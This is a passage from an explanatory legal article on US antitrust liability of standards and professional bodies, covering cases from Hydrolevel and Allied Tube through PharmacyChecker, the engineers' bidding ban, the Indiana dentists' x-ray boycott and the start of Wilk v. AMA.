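At ASME's suggestion, the trial judge told the jurors that they could hold the society liable only if it had ratified (approved) its agents' actions or if the agents had acted in its interests. The jury still found against ASME. The appeals court upheld the verdict on a broader theory, apparent authority, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

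A person has apparent authority when an organisation gives outsiders reason to believe that he speaks for it. Under general agency law, the organisation is then liable for certain wrongs he commits in that role, including fraud, misrepresentation and defamation, even if he acts only for himself. In 1929, for example, the Supreme Court held a railroad liable for an employee who had defrauded a customer with a forged shipping document for his own benefit. Such wrongs succeed partly because victims trust the organisation. Justice Blackmun thought this was also true of Hardin's reply, which relied on ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety. He saw no reason to give antitrust victims narrower rights than fraud victims.

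ASME objected that it had never approved the scheme. Blackmun answered that if approval were required, a society could avoid liability by not knowing what its committees did, which would encourage it to supervise them as little as possible.

ASME also pointed out that it had gained nothing, but Blackmun considered this irrelevant to the purpose of antitrust law. Hardin's reply did the same damage to competition whether he meant to help ASME, himself or somebody's employer. In Blackmun's view, societies most need to watch the volunteers who use their posts to help their employers, and requiring a benefit to the society would free it from liability in those cases.

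His main argument was about deterrence. Volunteers who know they can be sued may behave better, but only the society can change how all its committees work, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a strong incentive to do so. As evidence, he noted that after the Hydrolevel affair ASME had begun to publish its written answers to technical questions, and had found and corrected a few mistakes as a result.

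ASME also argued that treble damages are a punishment, which agency law does not normally impose on an organisation for what its agents do under apparent authority. Blackmun replied that treble damages also compensate victims and deter future violations. He rejected ASME's defence that it was a non-profit because it gained fees, prestige and influence from its codes.

The Court did not say how far this liability extends. Blackmun noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation of the code with reasonable support in health or safety. A subcommittee that had examined Hydrolevel's cutoff in good faith and found it dangerous would have had a much better defence. Chief Justice Burger refused to join the Court's reasoning. He would have upheld the verdict because the jury had found that ASME ratified its agents' conduct, and he thought the rest of the opinion unnecessary.

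### What it cost

The jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted the $800,000 that the other defendants had paid and trebled the remaining $2.5 million, for a judgment of $7.5 million. The appeals court said he should have trebled first and subtracted afterwards, which would have produced $9.1 million, and that he should have awarded lawyers' fees as well.

The appeals judges also found the jury's figure grossly excessive and ordered a new trial on damages. Hydrolevel had lost money in each of the six years before the ASME reply and had never reached 1% of the market. Its experts nevertheless assumed it would capture 10% to 25% and projected its losses as far ahead as 1988.

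At the retrial a jury awarded $1.1 million, which was trebled to $3.3 million. By then the claims for lawyers' fees exceeded $4 million. The Texas A&M case study reports that the case ended in a $4.75 million settlement, while Hoke reports a $4.5 million judgment.

The appeals court also suggested how a body could limit its damages. If Hydrolevel could not show that the June 1972 letter was inadequate, ASME would owe damages only up to a reasonable time after that date, because by then it had given Hydrolevel the means to correct the false impression. ASME never asked for this limit at trial, apparently because the argument fit poorly with its position that it was not responsible.

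### The case for sparing volunteers

Justice Powell, joined by Justices White and Rehnquist, thought the majority had created strict liability for non-profit associations. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a potentially crippling penalty. Such associations depend on occasional volunteers whom a small headquarters staff can hardly control. He thought no procedure could adequately protect a society from a member set on fraud, who could forge evidence or get round most safeguards.

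Powell also looked at who had benefited. McDonnell & Miller and Hartford had paid $800,000 between them, while ASME, which did not compete with Hydrolevel and had gained nothing, faced a judgment of more than $7 million. He questioned whether Section 1, which requires a conspiracy, covered ASME, since Hardin and James had acted against its interests, and he considered the society as much a victim as Hydrolevel. He also cited Senator Sherman, the sponsor of the 1890 Act, who had assured colleagues that his bill would not interfere with voluntary associations. Powell feared that societies would stop answering questions about their codes, which would help neither competition nor public safety.

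That fear did not come true for ASME, which kept answering questions and took more care over the answers. Powell's objection to the size of the penalty is stronger, and in 2004 Congress passed a statute that reduced some standards bodies' exposure to damages. Blackmun had expected plaintiffs to prefer suing a rich company over a non-profit society that a jury might sympathise with, but Powell pointed out that the opposite had happened in this case.

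### Two hundred and thirty new members

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets requirements for wiring in buildings. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered the code in 1988, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it unchanged, and another 19 states had adopted it with minor changes. Many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use a product that fell outside the code, and many insurers would not cover a building that did not comply with it.

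Almost all conduit, the tubing that holds a building's electrical wires, was steel when Indian Head began to sell a plastic version in 1980. Indian Head claimed that plastic conduit was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits, but there was some scientific basis for concern that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's expert panels agreed to add plastic conduit to the code. The proposal went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could accept or reject it.

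In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court described how Allied, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its own sales agents to plan their opposition to plastic conduit. The group recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their votes, and few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion.

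The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which let the vote stand because it concluded that the steel group had circumvented the rules without violating them. The association later approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in its 1987 code.

Indian Head sued in 1981. Allied admitted that it had conspired with the other steel interests to keep plastic out of the code and had a financial interest in doing so. Applying the rule of reason, a jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade, even though it had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury awarded $3.8 million, which would be trebled to $11.4 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought Allied's conduct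 was a form of lobbying and therefore immune from antitrust law.

### Why Noerr immunity did not protect Allied

The immunity takes its name from a 1961 case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. A group of railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this, even if the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors and used deceptive methods. The Court said that Congress had written the Act for business conduct, and that representative government depends on people being free to tell officials what they want. Later decisions extended Noerr immunity to lobbying the executive and to proceedings before agencies and courts, although deception is tolerated less in those settings. The immunity doesn't cover a sham, meaning conduct that is not genuinely aimed at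 getting the government to act.

Allied argued that because governments routinely adopted the electrical code, the association was in effect a legislature. Justice Brennan, writing for seven of the nine justices, disagreed because no government had given the association official authority, it was not accountable to the public, and some of those who voted on its code stood to gain from restraining trade. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had taken the same position earlier in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, arguing that the constitutional right to petition does not protect the lobbying of private organisations.

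Allied's stronger argument was that governments relied so heavily on the code that changing it was the most effective way to change the law. Allied said any effect on private buyers was therefore incidental to a genuine attempt to influence government. Brennan conceded that this argument had some force and that Allied's effort was no sham. But he thought immunity for everything companies do to influence government would cover far too much. It would protect competitors who fixed prices as long as they also proposed those prices to a regulator, and it could protect bribery, which is sometimes the most effective way to influence an official.

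Brennan looked at the context and nature of what Allied had done. The railroads in 1961 had tried to persuade the public and left the decision to the government, whereas Allied had recruited people to cast the votes and so made the decision itself. The association's members also included makers, distributors and buyers of conduit, so an agreement to leave a product out of the code was partly an implicit agreement not to trade in it. Antitrust law allows competitors to write standards together only on the understanding that they will do so impartially. Brennan admitted that the case was a close one, and emphasised that steel companies could still lobby governments directly or present accurate scientific evidence to the association.

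Allied had broken none of the association's rules, but this did not protect it from liability. Standards can help competition only if safeguards keep interested members from biasing them, and an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to prevent such bias. Allied's lawyer conceded that Noerr immunity would not apply if the association's rules gave steel manufacturers a veto over changes to the code.

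### The harm that Indian Head could recover

The decision covers only harm that a standard itself causes in the marketplace. If a government's valid action causes the harm, the people who urged that action are immune. Indian Head won damages only for the stigma of its product being left out of the code, which cost it sales even where the law permitted plastic conduit. It neither sought nor received damages for sales it lost because states or cities had written the code into law.

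Brennan accepted that the "lion's share" of the damage had come from that adoption into law. So the more widely governments adopt a code, the smaller the share of their losses that victims can recover on this theory. A company may have to pay for most of the damage it does by corrupting a voluntary standard, but for very little if every state enacts the standard soon afterwards.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Allied had violated the Sherman Act. It had agreed to consider that question but later dropped it, so its ruling denied Allied immunity and left the jury's finding in place.

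Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought Allied had a stronger claim to immunity than the railroads. The railroads had tried to sway public opinion in the hope that officials would notice, whereas the electrical code was itself proposed legislation that nearly every state would adopt. White complained that a test based on "context and nature" gave the lower courts no usable guidance. He also worried that a steel company that had won merely by arguing in good faith that plastic conduit was dangerous might have faced the same lawsuit, since it would have done Indian Head the same damage. More than 400 private organisations were writing codes at the time, and they relied on people from industry for their knowledge of the products.

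Brennan replied that the ruling covered people with an economic interest who exercise decision-making power, not those who only try to persuade others. This answers White's example of a company that only argues, but in many standards bodies the same experts both argue and vote. A manufacturer that votes honestly against a dangerous product has no Noerr immunity for the vote's effect on the market. It still has the ordinary protection of the rule of reason, which most lower courts were already applying to product standards, but it could face years of litigation before a jury accepted that its motives were honest.

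### Whether the body or the member pays

The industry body was liable in *Hydrolevel* because it had allowed a few people to speak in its name, while the member was liable in *Allied Tube* because it had taken control of the vote. The decisions are compatible, and a plaintiff can often sue both the body and the member. Hydrolevel did so, but the companies settled, leaving ASME as the only defendant at trial. According to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, Indian Head also sued the fire association but dropped it from the case before trial.

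The courts therefore never decided whether the fire association would have been liable. The association could have argued that it was also a victim of the steel companies. But its board had upheld the result while acknowledging that the steel group had circumvented the rules. Indian Head could have argued that this was ratification, which even the dissenters in *Hydrolevel* accepted as a ground for liability. A body weakens its position if it defends an outcome after learning that its process was abused.

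A member's rank in the organisation may make little difference to liability. James and Hardin held important posts in ASME, whereas most of Allied's recruits had only just joined the association. Allied was liable because it had organised and paid for their votes. Competitors who sit on a panel that judges another firm could each face a claim of this kind if they agreed in advance how to vote. The body could also face a claim if its officers then issued the verdict in its name.

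### Safeguards against biased judgments

The judges left it to industry bodies to design their own procedures, but the opinions in the two cases point to several safeguards.

- More than one person should review a judgment before it goes out. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said that, without some internal review, no individual should have the power to rule on the fitness of a competitor's product.
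- The body should guard against conflicts of interest. The appeals court accepted that ASME might have to staff its committees with business people, but said this gave it a duty to watch for the temptations they would face.
- Decisions should rest on objective expert judgment of the merits, and the body's procedures should stop members with an interest in suppressing a product from biasing the result. Brennan noted that some standards bodies consist of experts with no such interest.
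- The rules should prevent abuses such as packing a meeting, since obeying inadequate rules is not a defence.
- The body should publish its interpretations and correct mistakes promptly. The Supreme Court approved of ASME's decision to publish its answers, and the appeals court thought an adequate retraction could end the society's liability for further losses.

ASME adopted most of these. According to the Texas A&M case study, it raised the minimum number of reviewers for each interpretation from two to five. It also required staff and committee volunteers to sign conflict-of-interest pledges, and its letterhead for interpretations now included a notice that readers could appeal.

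Powell was right that such measures cannot stop every fraud. A pledge works only if the person signing it is honest, and James had concealed his role for four years, even during the society's own investigation. But a reviewer who asked where Hydrolevel's probe sat in the boiler might have seen the flaw in Hardin's reply without knowing his motives. Publishing the reply might have helped even more, because Hydrolevel took about nine months to discover it, while losing customers, and could have challenged it much sooner if ASME had printed it.

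## Can an industry body publish an adverse finding if it imposes no penalty?

In the United States, an industry body can usually publish an adverse finding if it imposes no penalty. Between June 1988 and March 1989, three federal appeals courts rejected antitrust claims by plaintiffs who said they had lost business because an association would not endorse their work. The judges distinguished between stating an opinion and enforcing it. An association that publishes its view of a product leaves buyers free to disagree, and it restrains trade only if it makes members, suppliers or customers act on that view or gets them to agree to do so. This distinction is easy to apply when some buyers ignore the association, but much harder when all of them follow it.

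### The operation that the Academy called experimental

Radial keratotomy is an operation for short sight. The surgeon makes shallow cuts in the cornea, which becomes flatter as it heals. American doctors began performing it in 1978, when nobody knew its long-term effects. A different operation, performed in Japan in the 1950s, had caused serious damage about ten years after surgery, and that damage could lead to blindness.

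In 1980 the National Advisory Eye Council, which advises the federal government's eye research institute, called the operation experimental and asked doctors to show restraint until they knew more. That June the board of the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the largest association of eye doctors, with more than 9,400 members, endorsed the Council's position. Its press release urged patients, doctors and hospitals to be cautious.

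Eight ophthalmologists sued, claiming that the press release came from a conspiracy among the Academy's members, who were also their competitors. After a month-long trial, the jury found for the Academy. The federal appeals court in Chicago affirmed on the broader ground that the case should not have gone to trial. Judge Easterbrook wrote in *Ronald A. Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology, Inc.* (1989), "There can be no restraint of trade without a restraint."

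The Academy had not told its members to stop performing the operation or to avoid colleagues who performed it, and it had disciplined nobody. It had not induced hospitals to bar the surgeons or insurers to refuse payment. The plaintiffs conceded that hospitals still let them operate and that many insurers still paid. One plaintiff performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 in 1983.

The plaintiffs thought they would have had more patients without the press release, and Easterbrook accepted that it had affected demand. But he saw this as part of competition, since doctors have no right to patients' good opinion and antitrust law does not oblige anyone to praise a competitor. He also reasoned that no single eye doctor can reduce the supply of treatment, because thousands are in practice and others will step in. This second argument would not help an industry body in a market with only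 five or six firms.

There was some evidence of hostility. The Academy had never before called a surgical procedure experimental, and its president admitted that he wanted to stop the operation's "proliferation". Easterbrook thought this irrelevant because animosity is not illegal unless it harms competition. He also rejected the argument that the Academy should have studied the operation before labelling it. If the label was false, misleading or mistaken, he wrote, the remedy was "more speech", not an antitrust suit.

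The surgeons had managed to answer the Academy. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described radial keratotomy as one of the most promoted developments in recent medical history, although many specialists still considered it unproven. By then the Academy's president was calling it an alternative treatment.

### An oil-well rod without a monogram

A sucker rod is a steel rod, 25 to 30 feet long, that connects the pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery on the surface. Manufacturers normally forged each rod from one piece. In 1980 Consolidated Metal Products developed a cheaper method, threading separate end pieces onto a shaft. It sold nearly 12 million feet of the new rod in 1981 without the monogram of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the only American body that set standards for oilfield equipment.

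The company applied for the monogram on 1 June 1981. Later that month a subcommittee of companies that used sucker rods noted that the new rod's tensile strength did not meet API's specification, and the staff member in charge withheld the monogram. After Consolidated threatened to sue, API set up a group to consider revising the specification. API licensed the rod on 15 April 1983. Consolidated sued a week later over the delay of almost two years.

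In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute*, Judge Wisdom (1988) upheld summary judgment for API even assuming that its delay in approving Consolidated's rods had no justification. He held that an association that evaluates products does not commit a per se violation by failing to approve one, whatever its reason, if it does not constrain others to follow its recommendations. Consolidated could still sell its rods to any oil company that wanted them.

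Under the rule of reason, Consolidated needed evidence of a conspiracy and of harm to the market, and it had neither. It had stopped claiming that its competitors had conspired with API. The specification set objective requirements, and API had approved another new design, a welded three-piece rod, while it was holding up Consolidated's. The subcommittee consisted of buyers, who had no reason to drive a supplier out of business. Consolidated had also told the court little about the size of the market or who else was in it. It wrote in its brief that it went into receivership after the oil boom collapsed, when it could not sell even rods with the monogram.

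Wisdom compared the monogram to a good review in *Consumer Reports*. Buyers rely on it because it saves them from testing products themselves. If API judged badly, buyers who tried unapproved rods would gradually find out and stop trusting the monogram. In the meantime, the manufacturer of an unapproved rod could offer a warranty, pay for independent tests or hand out free samples.

This argument works well for sucker rods, because a buyer can learn a lot about a rod by using it. It works less well for products whose faults are rare or slow to appear. A patient who had radial keratotomy in 1980 could not have known in 1981 whether it caused blindness after ten years. A mistaken finding about such a risk, whether too harsh or too lenient, could go uncorrected for a long time.

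Wisdom also worried that if every unjustified refusal led to a trial, federal courts would become boards of review for standards committees, and the threat of treble damages would discourage people from writing useful standards. Justice Powell had made much the same complaint in his *Hydrolevel* dissent.

### A standard for the members' own product

Clamp-All made a pipe coupling that was more durable and withstood more water pressure than a competing one designed by the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute, an association of pipe manufacturers, but its list price was typically four to five times as high. The Institute published a specification for its own design, which it called "approved", and persuaded private standards bodies and local plumbing authorities to refer to it. Clamp-All argued that buyers would mistake the Institute for a neutral certifier and assume that a coupling without its approval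 was inferior.

In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Judge Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, upheld the trial judge's decision to end the case before it reached the jury. The specification gave buyers a cheap way to check what they were getting, and if Clamp-All lost sales because buyers were better informed, that was not the kind of harm antitrust law prevents. There was also no significant evidence that the word "approved" had misled the buyers, who were builders, plumbers and contractors. Clamp-All's expert said normal users could easily be misled, but admitted that he had not asked any. Just as General Motors does not have to certify a Toyota, the Institute did not have to assess a competitor's product, since nobody took it for a general certifier.

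The Institute had not judged Clamp-All's coupling, so it had made no adverse finding about the company. Its defence depended on its openness about this. A body that claims to judge a whole industry would find it harder to explain leaving one firm out. Breyer also noted that a standard could be unlawful if it served no legitimate purpose, or if the firms behind it coerced a standards body into adopting it or kept rivals from competing for approval.

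Clamp-All's second complaint concerned the American Society of Sanitary Engineers, where a subcommittee had recommended a standard that graded couplings in three tiers and would have helped Clamp-All. The Institute then urged its members to attend the next meeting. Six of the sixteen people there were Institute members, and the subcommittee switched to the Institute's proposal for a single tier, which both couplings would have met. The society adopted neither version. Breyer said that Clamp-All would have to show, at a minimum, that the Institute had used unfair or improper methods to block a helpful standard. Attending and voting was not improper, unlike packing the meeting as in *Allied Tube*.

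### When every buyer follows the finding

The plaintiffs in these cases could still sell, and some customers still bought from them. A finding becomes more dangerous if every important customer treats it as decisive, but Judge Wisdom did not think this alone made it unlawful. Everyone agreed that API's monogram was very important to buyers, but he asked whether anything prevented them from ignoring it. In *Radiant Burners*, by contrast, the gas distributors had allegedly refused to supply gas for an unapproved burner.

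The boiler case, *Hydrolevel*, is harder to fit into this scheme. Easterbrook listed it among the cases involving "enforcement devices", but ASME had only sent a letter, which customers chose to believe. Wisdom had a better explanation. The boiler code had the force of law in most states, so a customer who ignored ASME's reading of it risked breaking the law. He also pointed to the collusion behind the letter. An industry body therefore cannot assume that its finding is mere opinion if governments have adopted the rule the body is interpreting.

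The antitrust scholar Lawrence Sullivan would have given firms more protection. According to Wisdom's summary, Sullivan thought it followed from *Radiant Burners* that even a purely advisory standard is illegal per se if it is unreasonable, because any other rule leaves too great a risk of injury to competition. Sullivan was right that advice can do as much damage as a boycott, but his rule would require judges to decide whether a rod was strong enough or an operation safe enough. Wisdom accepted only that an advisory standard may violate Section 1 under the rule of reason.

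Hospitals and insurers can make a professional body's opinion a condition of earning a living. In a suit against the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology, which certifies doctors, the plaintiffs said they had to buy its programme for maintaining certification. According to Shearman & Sterling's *ABPN Wins Dismissal Of Antitrust Challenge To Professional Certification Program*, the court held that hospitals and insurers, not the board, imposed the consequences of losing certification. The claim was about tying (selling one product on condition that the buyer takes another), so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a boycott claim.

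The same reasoning would have protected the Academy from blame for insurers' decisions. Department of Defense (1985) describes a case in which a hearing officer recommended that the military health plan refuse to pay for a patient's radial keratotomy, because the plan's own regulation excluded experimental procedures. The surgeon in such a case loses the fee no matter who first called the procedure experimental. But Easterbrook relied on the plaintiffs' concession that the Academy had not tried to coordinate with hospitals or insurers. The Academy would have lost its best argument if it had asked insurers to stop paying.

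### When a competitor makes the finding

Having buyers of rods judge the rod helped API. The Academy won even though its members competed with the plaintiffs. Wisdom wrote that a plaintiff can prove an unreasonable restraint by showing either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect, whereas Easterbrook insisted on effects. Evidence that a rival wrote the finding is therefore more useful to a plaintiff under Wisdom's approach, because it can help show why the body reached that finding.

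A more recent dispute tests both approaches. PharmacyChecker accredits online pharmacies and compares prices, including those of foreign pharmacies. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose members are state boards, runs competing accreditation programmes. In December 2018 it put PharmacyChecker on its list of "Not Recommended" sites. The Center for Safe Internet Pharmacies, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Mastercard, kept a similar list. In July 2019 Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began showing a red shield and a warning to people who clicked on PharmacyChecker's pages. PharmacyChecker said it lost 76% of its traffic from Bing.

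PharmacyChecker sued the association, the Center and others in New York for a group boycott, and also sued the association for false advertising. The judge refused an early request to order the company's removal from the list, but in March 2021 he let the claims against both bodies go ahead (Karas 2021, *PharmacyChecker.com, LLC v. National Association of Boards of Pharmacy*). He had to assume that the company's allegations were true, so he did not find that anyone had broken the law.

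Karas did not think *Schachar* stood in the way. He quoted an earlier New York decision that had treated it as a case about truthful comparisons between products. This is hard to reconcile with Easterbrook's opinion, which recommended more speech as the remedy even for false statements. The courts seem simply to disagree. The federal appeals court in New York held in 1988 that misleading advertising can support an antitrust claim, although judges should presume that its effect on competition is trivial. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption with proof that the statements:

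- were clearly false, clearly material and clearly likely to make reasonable people rely on them
- reached buyers who knew little about the subject
- continued for a long time
- were difficult for rivals to counter.

The 1988 case concerned monopolisation, but Karas applied its principles to Section 1. Clamp-All would have failed the second condition because its customers were professionals, but people looking for a cheap online pharmacy know much less about the subject. Network Law Review's 2026 digest lists a ruling involving ZenLeads in which the court treated an alleged misinformation campaign aimed at customers as potentially exclusionary.

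A false finding also carries a risk outside antitrust law, because the Lanham Act, the federal law against false advertising, does not require proof of an agreement among competitors. The title of a blog post by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2021), *industry group's safety/risk/legality claims were plausibly false or misleading*, indicates that PharmacyChecker's Lanham Act claim also survived. An industry body that calls a competitor's service unsafe or illegal may therefore have to defend the accuracy of its words even if it has never organised a boycott.

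### When members act without a spoken agreement

If an association publishes an adverse finding, and each member reads it and separately decides to stop dealing with the firm, the members have not violated Section 1 because they have not made an agreement. Breyer applied the same logic to prices in *Clamp-All*. Members of the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute had copied the industry leader's price list, but each could have decided to do so on its own.

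A plaintiff can still ask a court to infer an agreement. Karas looked first for parallel action, then for circumstances suggesting that the defendants had agreed on it beforehand. He found parallel action in the joint launch of a ".pharmacy" internet domain and in the listing, the advertisements and the Bing warning directed at PharmacyChecker, although these had happened months apart. He gave little weight to shared memberships and attendance at the same meetings, because these show only an opportunity to conspire.

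The groups' alleged discussions at the meetings counted for more. In 2011 the association and the Center talked about using the Center's members to cut off websites that promoted international online pharmacies. In 2012 the association adopted a recommendation to encourage the Center to support online services that did business only with legitimate pharmacy sites. No one was alleged to have mentioned PharmacyChecker at these meetings, so Karas did not count them as direct evidence of a boycott. But the meetings, together with later press releases in which the groups promoted each other's work or disparaged the company, were enough to make an agreement plausible.

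The Center's members had also adopted principles under which they used shared data to detect and target suspect pharmacy sites. The defendants said it was implausible that they had coerced companies as large as Google and Microsoft into a boycott. Karas replied that voluntary principles can plausibly influence the companies that sign up to them. Similarly, members of the New York Stock Exchange in *Silver* had agreed on joining to obey its orders. A body that wants its findings to remain opinions would do better not to ask members to promise in advance to act on them.

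The defendants also had only partial Noerr immunity. An advertisement urging the Senate to reject drug-import measures was protected, but articles warning the public about online pharmacies were not, at least at that stage of the case. Even the protected statements could serve as evidence of the groups' intent. Williams (2021), in *Pharmacy groups face antitrust battle for consumer campaign*, reported that lawyers reacted to the ruling by warning associations to be careful when they bring competitors together.

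At trial, or when a defendant asks for judgment without one, plausible allegations are not enough. The plaintiff must offer evidence that tends to rule out independent action, which Consolidated could not do. None of the later rulings reported in PharmacyChecker's litigation decides whether a warning list is an opinion or a boycott. Karas dismissed one defendant, the verification firm LegitScript, because his court had no jurisdiction over it, and the dispute with that firm continued in Oregon. Bloomberg Law's *LegitScript Loses Antitrust Appeal in Drug Import Legality Case* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court let the suit proceed in May 2025, holding that the alleged illegality of PharmacyChecker's business did not bar it from suing. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October, according to Mealey's' *High Court Denies Online Service’s Cert Bid To Review Antitrust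 Standing Ruling* (2025). In January 2026 the trial judge also dismissed LegitScript's counterclaims, according to PharmacyChecker's lawyers at Bona Law.

The federal appeals court in New York may since have made it easier to infer an agreement. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Mosaic Health Inc. v. Sanofi-Aventis U.S. LLC* describes the court as letting participation in a trade association, or use of the same lobbying firms, support an inference of conspiracy. The Chamber opposed the ruling and may have described it in the broadest terms. The court refused to rehear the case in December 2025. If the Chamber's description is accurate, members who separately drop a firm after their association criticises it have less protection in New York than Karas gave them in 2021.

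## Does a safety purpose excuse a restraint on competition?

In the United States, an industry body cannot justify a restraint on competition by showing that it made the public safer. It can argue that a safety rule helps competition, for example by telling buyers something they could not find out for themselves, and a court will weigh that argument under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out this distinction in a 1978 case about engineers' fees and has followed it since, although a federal appeals court once recognised a separate defence based on patient care.

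### Engineers who would not quote a price

About 12,000 of the National Society of Professional Engineers' 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who designed bridges, factories, airports and other structures for a fee. From 1964 the society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing price, and could turn to another engineer if they could not agree on the fee. If a client insisted on comparing prices before choosing, the engineer had to ask for a different procedure and give up the job if the client refused.

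The government sued in 1972. In its own account of the case, the society acknowledges that it conceded the ban's basic anticompetitive nature and defended it as reasonable. An economical design takes more testing and calculation than a wasteful one, so the society feared that engineers who won jobs with low bids would skimp on the design work, leaving clients with structures that cost more to build and might be unsafe.

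In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a ban on competitive bidding that the trial judge had held unlawful on its face, without examining whether price competition had ever produced dangerous engineering. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that the judge did not need to examine this. Despite its name, the rule of reason does not let a defendant raise every reasonable argument. Judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Whether an industry would do better with less competition is a question for Congress, which has exempted some industries, such as insurance and farm cooperatives, from the full reach of the Sherman Act.

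Stevens thought the safety argument confirmed the government's case. The ban could protect the public only by keeping fees above the level that bidding would have produced, which was the harm the government alleged. He called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Stevens did not claim that low bids were safe. A client might sensibly care more about quality than price, and an engineer might sensibly refuse to quote before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to hire engineers by much the same method as the society's. But those were choices by individual buyers and sellers, and the society had imposed its own view on every client, however simple the project or sophisticated the buyer. A badly designed bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer, but that did not justify the society's rule either. Cars, drugs,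 food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, and he wrote that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act.

The ruling still left room for some safety rules. Stevens accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition, and that deception is a proper subject for them. If the society wanted a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, it could ask the trial court to amend the order. In a footnote, he noted that courts had upheld safety restrictions a seller placed on how others marketed its products, if the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or protecting itself from liability.

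Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but thought Stevens had gone too far in suggesting that every professional rule with an overall anticompetitive effect was unlawful. He preferred to keep some flexibility for professions that had long regulated themselves.

The final order also restricted the society's speech, barring it from adopting any official opinion, policy statement or guideline that even implied that competitive bidding was unethical. The Court rejected the society's free speech objection because a court may restrict a proven offender's speech to undo the offence. An association that has only published a critical opinion has a much stronger defence, as the eye surgeons' case showed. The engineers' society tried a similar defence, arguing that it had never enforced the ban, but the trial judge found that it had policed compliance by contacting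 members and prospective clients.

### Dentists who withheld x-rays

Dental insurers in the 1970s tried to control costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. They asked dentists to send x-rays with their claims. The insurers' clerks looked at these first and passed doubtful cases to licensed dentists, who could recommend that the insurer refuse the claim or pay for a cheaper treatment.

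The Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85% of the state's dentists belonged, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send x-rays. By the mid-1970s the Association had become less enthusiastic because it feared antitrust liability, so in 1976 some dentists founded the Indiana Federation of Dentists to continue the campaign. They called it a union, hoping this would exempt it from the antitrust laws. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

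In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously restored an FTC order that an appeals court had overturned. The order required the Federation to stop withholding x-rays from insurers. Justice White declined to condemn the policy per se as a group boycott, but he found the rule of reason easy to apply because the dentists had agreed not to provide a service their customers wanted. The FTC did not need to prove market power because it had shown that, for years, insurers in two areas could not get the x-rays they asked for. An industry body with a small national share may therefore lose a rule-of-reason case if the plaintiff can show that its rule harmed competition in a particular area.

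The Federation argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on x-rays would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. White saw this as the same argument the engineers had made, that customers who got the information they wanted would make unwise and even dangerous choices. He added that customers should decide for themselves whether information is useful, and that insurers would eventually stop asking for x-rays if these were useless to them.

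White also thought the argument was weak on the facts. Insurers compete for the unions and employers that buy dental coverage, so they have a reason not to neglect patients. The Federation's experts said x-rays alone were generally inadequate, but the Federation could not identify any patient harmed by an insurer's decision. White wrote that the evidence would fall short even if concern for patients could sometimes justify such an agreement, so he did not completely rule out that possibility.

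Finally, the Federation claimed that Indiana law prohibited insurers' clerks from evaluating x-rays. White found no such law, but said that one would not have excused the Federation. As in the dressmakers' case, competitors may not collude to stop a practice just because it is illegal.

### Doctors who would not work with chiropractors

Chiropractors treat back pain and similar complaints mainly by manipulating the spine. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of American physicians, set up a Committee on Quackery, which worked to eliminate chiropractors. The AMA's ethical rules already barred physicians from associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners", and in 1966 the AMA labelled chiropractic an unscientific cult. This meant AMA members could not ethically refer patients to chiropractors, accept referrals from them, teach them or provide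 them with laboratory or x-ray services.

Four chiropractors sued the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1976, and a jury found for the AMA. The federal appeals court in Chicago ordered a new trial in 1983 because the jury had been allowed to consider the public interest in general. But the judges thought the ordinary rule of reason was too rigid for medicine, so they created what became known as the patient-care defence. Even if the chiropractors proved harm to competition, the AMA could still win by proving four things. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, Manion (1990) reviewed how this defence had fared at the second trial.

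1. The AMA had to show a genuine concern for scientific method in the care of its members' own patients. The trial judge had doubts, but accepted that it did, partly because it had attacked other unscientific treatments as well.
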